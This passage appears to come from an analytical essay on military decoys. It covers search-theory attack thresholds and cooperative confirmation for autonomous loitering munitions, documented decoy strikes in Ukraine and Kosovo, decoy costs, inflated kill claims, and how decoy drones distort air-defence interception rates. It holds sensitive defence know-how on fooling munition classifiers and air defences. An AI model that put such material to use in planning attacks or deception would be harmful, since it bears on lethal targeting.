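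The limit counts every false attack equally, whether the munition hits a plywood decoy or a bus. By adding decoys, the deceiver can force a shooter that observes the limit to hold back, even though an attack on a decoy harms no civilians. A shooter that could estimate the risk of hitting civilian objects separately from the risk of hitting decoys might set a strict limit for the first and accept more of the second. That would help only if its classifier could tell civilian objects from targets better than it could tell decoys from targets.

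### Changing the threshold during the flight

A munition can change its threshold during flight. A mistaken attack early in the sweep leaves most of the area unsearched, while one near the end leaves little. If there is no limit on false attacks, the best plan is to lower the threshold steadily and finish by attacking anything, since an unused munition is also wasted. AFIT researchers call this "go for broke".

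Kish and colleagues found that varying the threshold this way improved the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4 percent in the first example and 3.6 percent in the second. They doubted that the gain would always justify the added complexity.

Rosario derived a formula for the moment when the munition should start attacking everything. As a fraction of the sweep, with *n* false targets on average, it is

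1 − (1/n) × ln(c / (c − 1))

With 25 false targets and a quality parameter of 100, the munition attacks anything it finds only in the last 0.04 percent of the sweep, or about 0.7 seconds of a half-hour flight. The threshold starts falling before then, but more false targets make this final period even shorter. A strict limit on false attacks keeps the threshold nearly constant throughout the sweep.

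Varying the threshold helps much more when the share of real targets changes from place to place. In a third example, the shooter knows roughly where the target is, and the munition spirals outwards from that point. The search extends to ten times the standard deviation of the target's position, so its outer part contains many false targets but almost certainly not the real one. With a constant threshold and a 20 percent limit on false attacks, the munition attacks the target only 5.7 percent of the time. A variable threshold does substantially better because the munition can switch off its sensor once it has left the likely area. A smaller search area would give much of the same benefit.

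### Munitions that check each other's finds

A second munition can check what the first has found. Jacques simulated two munitions flying the same path in search of one target. In one version, each attacked whatever it recognised. In the other, both attacked only if the second confirmed the first's find, and otherwise both flew on. Each munition had a detection rate of 80 percent, so both recognised the target 64 percent of the time.

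The table shows how often the mission succeeded with a warhead that destroys its target 80 percent of the time. The first column gives the number of false attacks a single munition would make per square kilometre if it could keep searching after each one.

| False attacks per sq km | Success without confirmation | Success with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| 0.01 | 61.3% | 67.4% |
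| 0.05 | 20.4% | 48.5% |

Confirmation slightly lowers the success rate when false attacks are rare, because the pair misses more real targets, but more than doubles it when false attacks are common. With a weaker warhead that works half the time, confirmation raises the success rate from 14.3 to 37.5 percent at the highest false-attack rate.

In *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Dunkel (2002) found a similar crossover with eight munitions and several targets. The classifier classified false targets as real 20 percent of the time, and half of the attacks on real targets succeeded. Dunkel tuned each method to produce many kills and few false attacks.

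| False targets per 100 sq km | Kills, each munition alone | False attacks, each alone | Kills, with confirmation | False attacks, with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 0 | 1.89 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.35 | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 3.72 | 1.78 | 0.41 |

With no false targets, munitions that confirmed each other's finds killed slightly fewer targets than those that did not, because they spent time on repeated looks. At the highest density of false targets, they killed more targets and far fewer munitions were wasted. The two methods performed about equally at 2.5 false targets per 100 square kilometres, which corresponds to 0.005 false attacks per square kilometre.

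In a third version, any munition could attack an object that another had identified, without checking the identification, so one mistake could draw in several munitions. At every density, this version killed fewer targets than the munitions working alone. At the highest density, the tuning procedure produced settings under which the munitions never attacked anything. Gillen (2001) had already found in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes* that cooperative attacks alone could not make up for a higher rate of false attacks.

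The benefit of confirmation is less certain than these tables suggest. In Dunkel's first experiments, cooperating munitions did not kill more targets, and often killed fewer, because too many attacked the same target. The table comes from a second round, for which he changed both the decision rules and the measure of success. False attacks fell in both rounds, so that result is firmer. Gozaydin (2003), in *Analysis of Cooperative Behavior for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, also found that cooperation greatly reduced false attacks, but it significantly reduced kills as well.

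Both sets of simulations also treated repeated looks at a false target as separate random draws, although a decoy that has fooled one munition is more likely to fool the next. Jacques illustrates this with three kinds of false target, which a munition mistakes for real 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time. They make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of the false targets, so the average error rate is 10 percent. But an object that has fooled the first munition is more likely to be one of the convincing kind, so the chance that it fools the second rises to 14.5 percent.

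Good decoys make this effect stronger. In the earlier example of 900 pieces of clutter and 100 decoys, the average false-alarm rate was 9.5 percent. A second munition with the same rates would accept about 29 percent of the objects that had fooled the first. Jacques recommends that munitions approach from different directions so they are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. This could expose a flat dummy, but it would help less against an inflatable that looks real from every side.

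### Relying on intelligence about the number of decoys

All of these thresholds depend on knowing how many false targets to expect, and decoys are designed to mislead the people who estimate that number. Kish and colleagues write that the shooter can get it from intelligence about the enemy's forces, and Rosario describes the density as readily available. Kish assumes that the estimated distributions are correct. But if an analyst counts 30 dummy launchers as real, the munition's thresholds will be set for more real targets and fewer false ones than there are.

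Other AFIT students tested parts of the theory. Rosario reports that the success rates in a detailed simulation closely matched the predictions, and that another project used a remote-controlled car with a camera to look for coloured shapes. The experimenters knew how many false targets they had placed, so neither test shows how well the method would work against a deceptive enemy.

Rosario advises a shooter who is unsure how many false targets there are to overestimate the number, because the actual rate of false attacks will then stay below the chosen limit. He expects the resulting threshold to be close to the best one. Applying the formulas to the running example shows how much a wrong estimate could hurt performance.

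| Expected number | Actual number | Hits target, no limit | Hits false target, no limit | Hits target, 20% limit | Hits false target, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 53.5% | 31.8% | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| 25 | 100 | 26.2% | 71.6% | 31.9% | 55.9% |
| 100 | 25 | 46.9% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 32.0% | 53.6% | 17.7% | 20.0% |

Without a limit, overestimating the number of decoys lowers the chance of hitting the target only from 53.5 to 46.9 percent. With the limit, it lowers the chance from 48.3 to 19.4 percent, nearly as low as if the other 75 decoys existed. As in the earlier tank example, the deceiver could get most of the benefit of those decoys just by making the shooter believe in them.

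If the deceiver hides its decoys from intelligence instead, the shooter expects 25 false targets but faces 100. The munition then attacks a false target in 55.9 percent of sweeps, almost three times the limit. If the false targets include civilian objects, a commander may have approved the mission using a risk estimate that was far too low.

The deceiver could also exploit the shooter's expectations about where false targets are. In Kish's hypothetical mission, analysts divide the search area into zones with different densities of false targets, and the munition uses a higher threshold where they expect more. A deceiver that knew or guessed this could put its real launcher in the zone where the shooter knows of the most decoys, because the munition would be most likely to reject it there.

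*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) deals with a related problem in search theory, in which the searcher's beliefs about the target's location are wrong. It shows that the search plan that is best according to those beliefs is not the best in reality, and concludes that the problem of finding a plan that maximises the true chance of detection at every moment cannot be solved. It also proves that the true chance of detection under the original plan still approaches 100 percent if the search goes on long enough. A munition that destroys itself on the first convincing decoy cannot rely on that result, because more time in the air also gives it more chances to make a mistake.

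## Ground decoys in Ukraine and the missiles spent on them

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine was using HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, to hit Russian depots and supply lines from up to 50 miles away. Russia's defence minister ordered his generals to prioritise destroying such launchers, and Ukraine set out wooden copies of them. According to a Washington Post report from that August, republished by the Press Herald, Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at them.

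An anonymous senior Ukrainian official told the Post that the copies had drawn at least 10 Kalibrs after a few weeks. The reporters saw photographs of the copies, but the official is their only source for the number of missiles. Ukrainska Pravda later wrote that Russia had wasted the 10 missiles in the first week, although it cites the Post. It prices a Kalibr at between $1 million and $6.5 million, so 10 would have cost Russia $10 million to $65 million.

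The Pentagon said that same month that all the HIMARS it had supplied, 16 by its count, were accounted for. If both statements are true, Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at decoys without destroying any American-supplied HIMARS. Its precision in picking targets is still unknown, because it may also have fired at real launchers and missed.

### One strike, step by step

*False Targets, Real Survivability*, a Modern War Institute article by two US air defence officers assigned to support Ukraine, describes a strike on a fake Patriot battery from detection to the report of a kill. It gives no date or place, so the account may combine details from several strikes.

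Electronic intelligence from a satellite guides a Russian reconnaissance drone to the site. Analysts judge the site to be a Patriot battery, and the drone's crew picks out a launcher, a portable generator and the radar. They pass the coordinates to a second team, which sends several one-way attack drones at the radar. Russian state media report that a Patriot has been destroyed and publish the video. The next day, a Patriot shoots down a ballistic missile in the same area. Russian military bloggers rewatch the video and notice that the generator is the wrong type, the missiles seem to be wooden, and a crew member is calmly driving a tow truck up to the wrecked radar.

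| Step | What the Russians relied on | What could have exposed the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Electronic intelligence from a satellite | Comparing the signals with a real Patriot's |
| Identification | Drone video of the launcher, generator and radar | The wrong generator and the wooden missiles |
| Strike | Coordinates from the reconnaissance team | A closer look just before firing |
| Damage report | Video of the radar being hit | The tow truck, and whether Patriots nearby were still firing |

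The mistake happened at identification, and the later steps repeated it. The strike team received a set of coordinates, which look the same for a real radar and a wooden one.

The Russians would have had difficulty checking targets better. Jamming and air defences lead both sides to use cheap drones with low-resolution video, so a decoy doesn't have to be very detailed. Ukrainian Patriot crews keep their radar and radio emissions to a minimum, so a silent radar is only weak evidence of a decoy. A team also stays near the decoy to move its parts, as a real crew would, and tends to it after a strike. The Russians could have sent another drone for a closer look, but a real battery might have left by then.

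Detection can also start with a person on the ground. Ukrainska Pravda describes a HIMARS replica built on a modified truck, which a crew drove around as bait for missiles. Specialists in a second vehicle tried to identify informers who reported the replica's movements to the Russians.

### An inflatable launcher and a fake fighter jet

In August 2024, Russian forces were following an M270 rocket launcher that had just fired in support of Ukraine's offensive in the Kursk region. According to Kyiv Post, they lost sight of it when it drove off. One of their drones then seemed to find it among trees in Ukraine's Sumy region. They fired an Iskander-M ballistic missile, worth about $3 million, at what was apparently an inflatable copy.

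The Russians had good reason to expect a real launcher there, because they had just watched one fire. In Bayesian terms, the salvo raised the prior odds that anything nearby that looked like an M270 was real. A decoy close to a launcher that has just fired can therefore draw a missile even if it is less convincing than a decoy in an empty field would need to be.

The evidence that it was an inflatable is weak. Kyiv Post relies on a blogger in Prague, who said it was made by the Czech firm Inflatech. The firm's chief executive, Vojtech Fresser, told reporters only that he had learned of such a strike from open sources, according to ANSA's *Presentazione di nuovi veicoli militari in Repubblica Ceca* (2024).

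There is better evidence for a more recent case. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a drone from Russia's elite Rubicon unit flew 200 km behind the front and hit what looked like an F-16 at an air base near Kropyvnytskyi. The drone's video showed that the air intake was the wrong shape and the wings drooped, and the Russian side conceded that the aircraft was a fake. The operators could have seen these flaws before impact, but by then they had already sent the drone 200 km.

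Real aircraft can also serve as decoys. The United States has given Ukraine old F-16s that cannot fly, for training. Up close, details such as the antennas on the nose distinguish them from Ukraine's working F-16s, but a drone operator would find these details much harder to notice than drooping wings.

### What the decoys cost

Ukraine's largest steelmaker, Metinvest, began making fake weapons from scrap in 2022 to protect its own plants. By September 2023 it had supplied more than 250 decoys to the army and could make 10 to 15 a month, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times report. A copy of a Soviet-designed D-20 howitzer took four days to build, an American M777 howitzer two weeks and a large radar up to a month. Each decoy cost between a few hundred and a few thousand euros.

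Inflatech's products are more expensive, at $10,000 to $100,000 according to Reuters' *Czech company sees boom in market for inflatable dummy tanks, HIMARS*. In March 2023 the firm was making up to 50 decoys a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inflatable tanks and missiles* (2023). Fresser would not say whether Ukraine used any of them, so the firm's output doesn't show how many inflatables were at the front.

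The volunteers' dummy anti-tank missile launchers mentioned earlier, which copy Ukraine's Stugna, are among the cheapest decoys. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the first ones cost $78 to $104 each and later ones about $26, a figure that probably leaves out the volunteers' labour. The volunteers sent up to 200 to the front.

The next table sets these costs beside what Russia reportedly spent on each decoy, and gives the source of each claim.

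| Decoy | Cost of the decoy | What Russia reportedly fired | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden HIMARS | Not given | At least 10 Kalibr missiles, $1–6.5 million each | An anonymous Ukrainian official |
| Metinvest radar | $1,000 | Kh-35 missiles costing about €1 million | A Metinvest manager |
| Inflatable M270 | $10,000–100,000 (all Inflatech models) | One Iskander-M, about $3 million | A blogger in Prague |
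| Home-made Stugna | About $26 | Some 20 rounds, about $20,000 | A voice in a soldier's video |
| Fake F-16 | Not given | One BM-35 drone | The drone's video, and the Russian side |

Nearly every claim in the table comes from the decoy's maker, its user or an outside observer. Only the last row includes an admission by the side that fired. Makers and soldiers are more likely to mention a $26 decoy that drew 20 shells than one that drew none.

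Metinvest's figures come closest to a success rate. In a Wall Street Journal report that Metinvest (2023) republished in adapted form, the head of the workshop says the Russians had struck about half of the 250 decoys. At $1,000 each, the decoys would have cost roughly $2,000 for every one struck. But a company spokesman told CNN in 2023 that the Russians had destroyed "many hundreds" (Bell, Tarasova and Bairin, *True to life but without the price tag*). Half of 250 is 125, so either at least one of these figures is wrong or they cover different periods.

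Even if the figure of half is right, it is not a false-alarm rate, because Metinvest cannot know how many of its decoys the Russians examined. A decoy that is still standing may have been recognised as a fake, or nobody may have looked at it. One that was hit may have been struck by a shell that was not aimed at it.

Metinvest's designers don't make this distinction. If a decoy stays in the field too long, they change the design. They have added metal to the decoy howitzers so the barrels can heat up, and found that a smoke bomb inside the barrel imitates the heat of firing. The workshop head says troops have to treat a decoy like a real gun, digging trenches around it and covering it with a net, because the Russians are "not fools".

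### Russia's decoys

Russia had decoys before the invasion and spent at least 48 million roubles on inflatable ones in 2021, according to Militarnyi. It also buys them from China. In November 2026, Militarnyi summarised a Telegraph investigation that found inflatable aircraft on Chinese and Russian online marketplaces, some for a few hundred dollars. Some sellers reported hundreds of completed orders in their listings.

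The size of this trade is uncertain. The Telegraph found that since the invasion Russia had imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of Chinese goods under a customs code that decoy makers use. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, puts what appear to be the same imports at about €110 million and treats them all as inflatable weapons. Militarnyi points out that the code also covers sports and tourism equipment, so the total is at best an upper limit on the value of decoys bought under it.

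Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that Russia has set up false firing positions with mannequins along roads in occupied territory to imitate mobile air-defence teams. Ukrainian drones that search for targets along those roads would have to attack the positions, avoid them or take time to check them.

Even less is known about how well Russia's decoys work than about Ukraine's. The Wall Street Journal called their effectiveness uncertain in 2023, and Militarnyi's 2026 report gives no count of Ukrainian strikes on them. Ukrainian units publish footage of the decoys they have recognised, but they have little reason to publicise the ones they hit by mistake.

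### Claiming more kills than there were targets

The US had sent Ukraine 16 HIMARS by August 2022, and a US diplomat told the Post that Russia claimed to have hit more than that. The Modern War Institute article reports that Russian officials also claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025, and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven Patriot batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots.

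If a "system" means a battery, at least three of the ten claims were false even if Ukraine had lost all seven batteries it received. The share of true claims cannot be higher than the number of targets the enemy had divided by the number claimed, here 7 out of 10. The actual share would be lower because some batteries were still in use. But a battery has several launchers, and Russian officials may have counted a single launcher as a system. Equipment can also be hit, repaired and hit again.

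The Modern War Institute article treats the excess as proof that Ukraine's decoys work. It is some evidence, but Russian officials could also have reported misses as hits, counted the same strike twice or made claims up. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, told the Post that decoys probably explained part of the gap. He thought Russian forces who believed they had hit a HIMARS would say so.

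Ukraine has its own reason to mislead, since it can pass off a real loss as a decoy. In July 2024, Russia released a video of an Iskander strike on what it said were two Patriot launchers and a radar near the port of Yuzhne. Ukraine's air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, replied that they were decoys, according to Kyiv Post. He thanked the suppliers of "high-quality models" and added that Russia now had fewer Iskanders, according to SOFX's *Ukrainian Forces Deceive Russia with Dummy Targets*. Kyiv Post also reports that Russian bloggers celebrated a hit on an IRIS-T air defence system, while Ukrainian commentators said it was a decoy on the site of an S-300 that Russia had destroyed earlier.

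After Ukraine retreated from Avdiivka in 2024, pro-war Russian channels reported that soldiers had captured a fake Sentinel radar, and marvelled that it was hard to recognise as a fake even on the ground. Their report is good evidence that the copy was realistic, because admitting this went against their interest, but it is not evidence that anyone had fired at it.

### Learning the wrong precision

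False kill counts can also mislead the shooter about its own classifier. Suppose it fires at 100 objects, of which 30 are real launchers and 70 are decoys, and every shot hits. The classifier's precision is 30 percent. If analysts later recognise half of the decoys, they record 65 kills, and the shooter believes the precision is 65 percent.

The mistake also distorts the shooter's estimate of the ratio of fakes to real launchers. If the classifier has a likelihood ratio of 9, a precision of 30 percent means the ratio is 21 to 1, while 65 percent would mean it is only about 5 to 1. By the earlier threshold rule, a shooter that believed the higher precision would require less than a quarter of the evidence it should before firing, and would waste more missiles.

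It might also train its software on the results. The 35 unrecognised decoys would then enter the training data wrongly labelled as confirmed launchers, so the classifier would learn to accept more decoys like them.

A decoy can be designed to mislead the damage report too. Ukrainska Pravda cites a French military journal's list of requirements for modern decoys, which includes a mechanism that imitates an explosion and fire after a hit. An analyst who looks for smoke and flames would count the decoy as a destroyed weapon. The damage report is a useful check only if it is based on something the decoy does not imitate, such as whether the enemy's rocket fire decreases.

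### NATO's count in Kosovo

A shooter can check its claims properly if it later controls the ground. NATO had this chance in 1999, after a 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Yugoslav forces hid their vehicles and set out decoys, and NATO pilots mostly stayed at medium altitude to avoid air defences. The figures below come from a table in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000).

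| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

For the September figures, NATO's investigators visited 429 locations and compared pilots' reports with other evidence. They accepted a strike if at least one further source supported it, such as cockpit video, satellite images or a wreck. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the results for 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

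- 26 left a wreck that the investigators found.
- 67 had support from other sources.
- 19 were duplicate reports.
- 60 were impossible to confirm.
- 9 had hit decoys.

In an answer recorded in Hansard (2000), the British government said the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. Newsweek's figure of 14 matches the tanks alone, so part of the dispute is about what to count.

Decoys explain only a small part of the gap. Of the 162 reports left after removing duplicates, 9 were of decoys, or about 6 percent. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 43 percent, but many of those strikes could have missed. Across all types of target, Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes.

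These counts include only the decoys that investigators recognised. Cockpit video could confirm that a bomb had hit something shaped like a tank, but not that it was a tank. If the pilot and the analyst relied on the same view, the second source was not an independent check. Some of the 67 strikes that NATO accepted without a wreck may therefore also have hit decoys.

NATO explained the missing wrecks by saying that the Serbs had towed them away. The Independent reports that NATO cited tracks left by dragged tanks. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the Serbs had about a hundred heavy transporters during their withdrawal, though the article's writer had been a consultant on the US Air Force's analysis of the war. However, *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, reports that a separate team inspected almost all the strike sites and found no drag marks. Yugoslavia's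 arms-control declarations also showed only nine fewer tanks in 2000 than in 1999, out of 1,025. RAND cautions that Yugoslavia may have misreported these figures and that they cannot replace an inspection. It concludes that NATO probably destroyed few vehicles outright.

In *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019), Haun describes returning in 2010 to six places he had attacked as an A-10 pilot and checking his own reports. Villagers confirmed his reports wherever he had seen the target itself. They did not confirm his report of an attack on a barn, where he had inferred from nearby tracks and earthworks that military vehicles were inside. Unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas where the Serbs had put many of their decoys, so his visits provide little evidence of how often decoys fooled him.

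Haun also argues that counting tanks was the wrong way to judge the campaign. The air strikes made the Serbs hide their tanks but did not stop them from expelling Kosovo Albanians with rifles and stolen cars, which even an accurate count of destroyed tanks would not have shown.

### Whether decoys save real weapons

One of Ukraine's decoy producers told Ukrainska Pravda anonymously that scattering decoys indiscriminately can do harm, because the Russians may start to reconnoitre more thoroughly instead of firing at whatever they see. The extra reconnaissance uses up drone flights and time, but it may also lead them to real weapons they would otherwise have missed. Too many obvious fakes can therefore lead the shooter to add the second look that, as in the earlier examples, restores its precision.

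Others see delay as a benefit. Litnarovych reports in *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* that Viktor Talanov, the inflatable decoy designer, says doubt alone slows the enemy's decisions. The Modern War Institute article argues that a decoy has done its job even if the enemy eventually recognises it, because the real unit has had time to fire or move. Whether closer reconnaissance helps or harms the deceiver may therefore depend on how quickly the real weapon can leave. A HIMARS can drive away within minutes, but a large radar or an airfield full of F-16s cannot.

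The same anonymous producer said that military experts believe proper use of decoys could reduce equipment losses by 30 to 50 percent. Ukrainska Pravda names neither the experts nor a study, and the producer was arguing that the army should use decoys more systematically. The figure is possible if the shooter has too few missiles for everything it flags and picks among the flagged objects at random. Losses then fall by the share of flagged objects that are decoys, so a reduction of 30 to 50 percent would require three to five decoys in every ten. As shown earlier, decoys save no equipment from a shooter with enough missiles for everything it flags.

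The producer also said that every dummy Patriot destroyed spares a real one. That is true only if the Russians would otherwise have found a real Patriot and fired the same weapon at it. They might have fired at something else, such as a city, as the analyst Rob Lee pointed out to the Post about the Kalibrs. In that case the decoy would still have been useful, but it would not have saved a launcher.

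Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, suggested in 2024 that suppliers could deliver each HIMARS with three dummies and a manual for using them. A shooter who could not tell the four apart would fire at the real launcher a quarter of the time. Ukraine's General Staff would not discuss its use of decoys with Ukrainska Pravda, so the ratio of decoys to real weapons at the front is unknown. Without that ratio, or a count of the real and fake weapons the Russians examined, nobody outside the two armies can calculate how far decoys have lowered Russian precision.

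In most of these strikes, drone crews and analysts judged from video whether the target was real, and someone approved the missile. Their mistakes show that decoys can fool trained observers who have poor pictures and little time. A software classifier given the same video might notice the wrong generator more reliably, or it might accept anything with the outline of a launcher. A person who watched an M270 fire and then lost sight of it has reason to expect a launcher nearby, but software that judges each image separately can't use that earlier sighting.

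## Decoy drones and the drain on air defence

Russia's drone raids on Ukraine contain a lower proportion of decoys than most of the earlier examples, about two for every three armed drones. But radar can hardly distinguish the two, so the air defence often has to use resources on both.

### A point on the radar

The main armed drone is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2. It usually carries 50 kg of explosives. The Gerbera and the Parodiya are smaller and would return a weaker radar echo without their Luneburg lenses. A Luneburg lens is a ball that focuses radar waves onto a metal surface on its far side, which reflects them back towards the radar and makes the echo as strong as that of a much larger object.

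The air defence cannot tell a drone's shape from what Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, described as "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. A decoy that matches a Shahed on these measures and in echo strength has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Changing the threshold therefore does not help, because the air defence can only engage every such point or let them all through.

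Letting all the drones through would be far worse than firing at them all. Suppose a Shahed that gets through does $500,000 of damage on average, and an interceptor costs $2,500 and always hits. Firing is then worthwhile as long as at least one in 200 incoming drones is a Shahed, and in the Russian raids about 120 in 200 are.

Ihnat's description comes from an Associated Press investigation in late 2024, summarised in Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*. The investigation traced the decoys to a factory in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone in Tatarstan. A person familiar with Russian drone production said anonymously that Russia had drawn up a plan in late 2022, called Operation False Target, to fly armed drones with dozens of decoys, some stuffed with rags or foam.

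The factory had also started making drones with thermobaric warheads, whose heat and pressure can penetrate thick walls. The electronics expert Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that 3 to 5 percent of all drones carried them, and both he and the anonymous source estimated that more than half were decoys. By these estimates, 100 points on the radar would include fewer than 50 armed drones, three to five of them with the especially deadly thermobaric warheads, but the radar could not show which were which.

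### Decoys with cameras and warheads

According to Ukrinform, some decoys carry cameras that send live video, so Russia can locate air defence positions before the decoy is shot down. Anokhin (2026) reports in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* that some carry small shaped-charge munitions. A Gerbera with a camera or a charge is worth shooting down, so it counts as a real target, though a less valuable one than a Shahed.

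Russia has since turned the Gerbera into a weapon. In *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, Rushton (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, an enlarged version called the Gerbera-2 has a 25 kg warhead, a range of 1,200 km and a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptors. An air defence trained to recognise and ignore Gerberas would now risk letting armed ones through.

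Russia also puts fake weapons on real drones. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that some Shaheds carry mock-ups of the R-60, an air-to-air missile. A few Shaheds have carried real R-60s since late 2025, so aircrews approaching one have to consider that it might shoot back. Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says the mock-ups are meant to intimidate aircrews and attract interceptor units. A Shahed with a mock-up is still a real target, but the fake missile can make it seem more urgent than it is.

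### The share of decoys

Ukrainian officials have published approximate numbers of armed drones since 8 September 2025. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* reports Ihnat's October 2025 estimate of about 60 percent Shaheds and 40 percent decoys. For December, Anokhin counts 3,065 armed drones among 5,131 launches, leaving 40 percent as decoys. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII*, gives 38 percent for the same month.

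Anokhin's figures for 2025 imply that 41 percent of the drones were decoys. But for January to August he assumed that 59 percent of each month's drones were armed, so his figures cannot show whether the share of decoys changed before September.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* put decoys at 35 to 40 percent of large raids in the summer. It also reported that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys during the year, which would make decoys 45 percent of the total.

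Since then Russia has launched many more jet-powered Shaheds, and recent figures count decoys together with propeller-driven Shaheds. h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) reports just over 1,900 launches in the last full week of November, including 1,126 jets. If all the jets were armed, at most 41 percent of the launches were decoys. In Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026), Ihnat says jets make up as much as 95 percent of launches on some days, which would leave at most 5 percent for decoys.

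| Period | Decoys among launches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | More than half | Beskrestnov and an anonymous source |
| October 2025 | About 40% | Air force spokesman |
| December 2025 | 38–40% | Welsch and Anokhin |
| Summer 2026, large raids | 35–40% | Frontliner |
| 22–28 November 2026 | At most 41% | Calculated from the number of jets |
| Some days in November 2026 | At most 5% | Calculated from the share of jets |

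All these shares are uncertain because the air force cannot identify every drone either. For the December raids that Anokhin lists, most counts of armed drones are round numbers, such as 300 or 400.

The mix also changes from raid to raid. Anokhin writes that the share of armed drones usually falls in mass attacks and can reach 80 percent in small, targeted ones. His own examples only partly support this. Decoys made up 54 percent of the 653 drones Russia launched on 5–6 December, but only 37 percent of the 635 it launched on 22–23 December. An air defence that set its tactics by the monthly average would have expected too few decoys on the first night and too many on the second.

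Russia can also stop using one type of decoy for a while. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia used unusual drones in attack on Kyiv region, expert reveals* (2026) describes dozens of Parodiyas circling over the Kyiv region on 2 May, after several months in which Russia had used few of them.

Russia's move to jet-powered drones may make its existing decoys less useful. Welsch (2026) writes in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* that the jet-powered Geran-4 is roughly three times as fast as the Geran-2. A propeller-driven decoy cannot match that speed, which radar measures directly. Gerberas can still hide ordinary Shaheds, but Russia would need a faster and probably more expensive decoy to hide the jets.

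### What an interception rate counts

Ukraine reports the share of drones it stops, and decoys count towards the total. Suppose Russia sends 1,000 armed drones and Ukraine stops 700 of them. The table shows how adding 700 decoys would change the interception rate.

| Raid | Drones stopped | Interception rate | Armed drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 300 |
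| 700 decoys, all stopped | 1,400 of 1,700 | 82% | 300 |
| 700 decoys, all ignored | 700 of 1,700 | 41% | 300 |

The damage is the same in all three cases. The third would be best for Ukraine, because Ukraine would have recognised the decoys and saved its ammunition, but that case has the lowest interception rate.

In December 2025, according to Welsch, 987 of the 5,131 drones got through, an interception rate of 81 percent. If Ukraine stopped decoys and armed drones equally often, it stopped 81 percent of the armed ones. If it stopped every decoy, all 987 were armed, and it stopped only 68 percent of the 3,065 armed drones in Anokhin's count. The true rate for armed drones is probably between the two, though it could be above 81 percent if Ukraine let decoys through more often than armed drones.

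Anokhin counts 886 hits that month, which is 17 percent of all drones but 29 percent of the armed ones. His "interceptions" column is launches minus hits, so a drone that crashed on its own or flew past its target counts as intercepted. Misses probably explain most of the difference between his 886 hits and Welsch's 987 drones that got through. Welsch reports that 130 of the 1,052 drones and missiles that got through in December missed their targets.

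Ukraine's totals for stopped drones also include those that electronic jamming sent off course, so the figure of 4,144 for December does not measure how much ammunition Ukraine used.

Decoys also complicate comparisons between types of drone. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine stopped 77 percent of the jets and 91 percent of the other drones, which included decoys. About 255 jets and 70 other drones got through. If half of the other drones launched were decoys and Ukraine stopped every decoy, it stopped only about 82 percent of the ordinary Shaheds. Much of the apparent difference between jets and ordinary Shaheds could therefore come from the decoys.

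The same problem affects the trend in the interception rate. Welsch reports that the rate fell from 98 percent in February 2025 to 80 percent that October, recovered to 90 percent in June 2026 and slipped to 87 percent in July. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), an open-source tally, gives 82 percent for night raids in November. Welsch attributes the July decline mainly to faster drones. If Russia also replaced some decoys with armed jets, that could have lowered the rate further even if Ukraine stopped each type as often as before.

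Large raids have the lowest hit rates, sometimes about 5 percent of the drones launched, compared with 40 to 50 percent in some raids of 100 to 200 drones. Decoys may still help despite these low rates. Anokhin notes that drones hit more often near the front or the border, where flights are short, while some of the least successful raids went deep into Ukraine. Raids of more than 400 drones also usually accompany missiles, and he thinks their main purpose is to exhaust the air defence so that more missiles get through. If he is right, any benefit would appear in the missiles' hit rate.

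### When a decoy pays for itself

Counting only munitions, a decoy pays for itself if

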